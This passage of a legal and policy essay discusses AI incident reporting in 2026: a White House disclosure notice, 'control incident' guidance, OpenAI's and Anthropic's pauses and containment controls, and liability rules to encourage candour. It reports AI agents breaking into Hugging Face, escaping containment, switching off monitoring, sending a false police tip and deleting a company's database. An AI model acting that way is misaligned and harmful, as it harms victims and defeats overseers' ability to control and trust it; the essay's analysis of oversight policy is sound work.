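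The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that President Trump set up to oversee advanced AI, responded on 9 October with a notice telling all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, which it called "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the Force didn't explain how it would enforce the demand or what the penalty would be. The notice cites a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but the notice is neither a statute nor a regulation. Companies still have some reason to comply, because the FTC's chairman is one of the Force's leaders and the government had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

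The Force then put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports a timetable that would run into early 2027. Three federal agencies that deal with technical standards and cybersecurity also published voluntary guidance in October. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. It also covers near misses. OpenAI's escapes would generally meet that definition. No binding federal reporting rule had followed by early December 2026.

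A disclosure deadline that starts at discovery does not limit how long discovery can take. Anthropic's model sent the false tip on 18 July. The company found it 72 days later and disclosed it 11 days after that, so it would have met a 15-day deadline like California's even though the police waited 83 days. A rule that also penalised late discovery would give companies a reason to search their logs sooner.

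### What the companies changed, and why

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, according to Axios, and paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's changes. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before release.

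Cutting off internet access is probably the most useful of these changes because, unlike the halting system, it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. In July OpenAI learned of the attack days after it happened, so a faster switch would have helped only if its monitoring had also improved. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, which left little time for anyone to notice and stop it.

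Anthropic has also cut its internal tests off from the live internet for now. The order of events is the only evidence of what caused either company's changes.

| 2026 | What the company did | Legal pressure by then |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face had told law enforcement; no lawsuit |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its first pause | A letter from fifteen attorneys general; no lawsuit |
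| 20 September | OpenAI begins its second pause | Still no lawsuit over the intrusion; California's subpoena came that month |
| 9 October | Anthropic discloses the false tip and other incidents | No known lawsuit over its agents' conduct |
| November | OpenAI describes its new controls | The nonprofit LASST had sued; California sued on 16 November |

Both pauses began before anyone had sued OpenAI over the intrusion, so a lawsuit can't have caused them, though fear of one might have. There are simpler explanations. OpenAI began the second pause after a research model gained limited internet access, which is an engineering reason to stop. Its business customers would also hesitate to buy agents that break into other companies, and the attorneys general had asked it to stop the tests until it could show they were safe. All these pressures to stop arose within a few weeks of each other, so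 liability deserves some credit, but nobody can say how much.

Disclosure gives a slightly better test of Ramakrishnan's argument, which predicts that a company facing lawsuits will say less. OpenAI's admission in July fits that prediction, since Hugging Face had already published its account and was looking for the culprit. Anthropic's disclosures fit it less well, because Anthropic found most of its incidents in its own records and some victims might never have noticed. In October and early November, with LASST's suit pending, OpenAI also reported that its agents could switch off monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Boone reports that California's complaint relies on both findings. Other developers may respond by publishing less.

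Anthropic may have had a further reason for candour, because it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October. Under American securities law, a company that leaves an important fact out of its share prospectus is liable to investors even if it took care. That is a harsh rule a company can avoid by disclosing, much as the theory of penalty defaults recommends. But the rule protects investors, and it doesn't apply to a private company that isn't selling shares to the public.

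OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose, so their conduct can't show how many other companies stayed silent for fear of lawsuits.

### Rules meant to get both safety and candour

Hoefer explains that a good incident report is risky to write because it records what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which is the evidence a claimant or prosecutor needs. Lawmakers could make such reports privileged, so that nobody can use them in court. Under American air crash law, claimants can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash in a suit for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI agents would protect the developer's analysis of an intrusion but leave its logs open to the victim.

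Companies already use lawyer-client privilege as a cruder form of protection. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators about how companies respond to hacking. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to put recommendations in writing, or not to write a report at all, because a court might order the company to hand it over. A privilege for reports sent to a regulator would remove that reason for writing less.

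Privilege does disadvantage victims, since the engineering firm might need the developer's own analysis to prove carelessness. A privilege for that analysis does less damage under strict liability than under negligence, because the firm would only have to prove that the agent deleted the firm's records, and the logs would be enough to prove that.

Logs need their own rule, because a developer can avoid producing damaging ones by keeping none. Courts can draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing records would have hurt the company. But American federal courts can tell a jury to presume this about lost electronic records only if the company meant to keep them from the other side, and the duty to preserve records normally starts when a lawsuit is foreseeable. A developer that never recorded what its agents did is therefore fairly safe from this inference. Kierans and colleagues argue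 that voluntary standards can still count in court, because judges use them to decide what reasonable care requires. If so, a judge could treat a developer without tamper-resistant logs as careless, since the October guidance recommends them.

When logs are missing, the inference against the developer has to be strong enough that the developer doesn't gain by not keeping them. If the logs would make the developer certain to owe $4 million, and missing logs would make it only 50% likely to owe that amount, the developer saves an expected $2 million by not keeping them.

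Regulators can also reduce penalties for companies that report promptly. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it within 21 days and fix it, though it can still recover what they saved by breaking the law. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action, and if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. A later study by Short and Toffel found that companies that reported themselves went on to comply better, though the programme was voluntary and may have attracted companies already trying to improve. This is still the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that leniency works best when combined with the threat of enforcement.

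When detection is unlikely, firms need a large penalty discount to make reporting worthwhile. If a company has a 25% chance of being caught and would then pay $10 million, silence costs it $2.5 million on average. Reporting is cheaper only if the regulator cuts the penalty by more than three-quarters. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. As described, the policy would still let victims sue, which is fair to them but leaves developers with much of their reason to stay quiet.

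Ramakrishnan suggests adding damages when a developer failed to disclose a harm or didn't take reasonable steps to discover it. In the four-firm example, the developer would stay silent unless a firm that found out could collect more than four times its loss. As with Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier, a developer that told everyone would pay only ordinary damages. The penalty for failing to look matters just as much, because a developer could otherwise avoid the added damages by never searching its logs.

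Ramakrishnan would also consider extra damages for developers that hadn't hired independent investigators, and personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and wants the law to give outsiders power to check whether developers are investigating their own risks. Outside testers currently depend on developers for access to their models, so they have a strong reason not to offend the developers.
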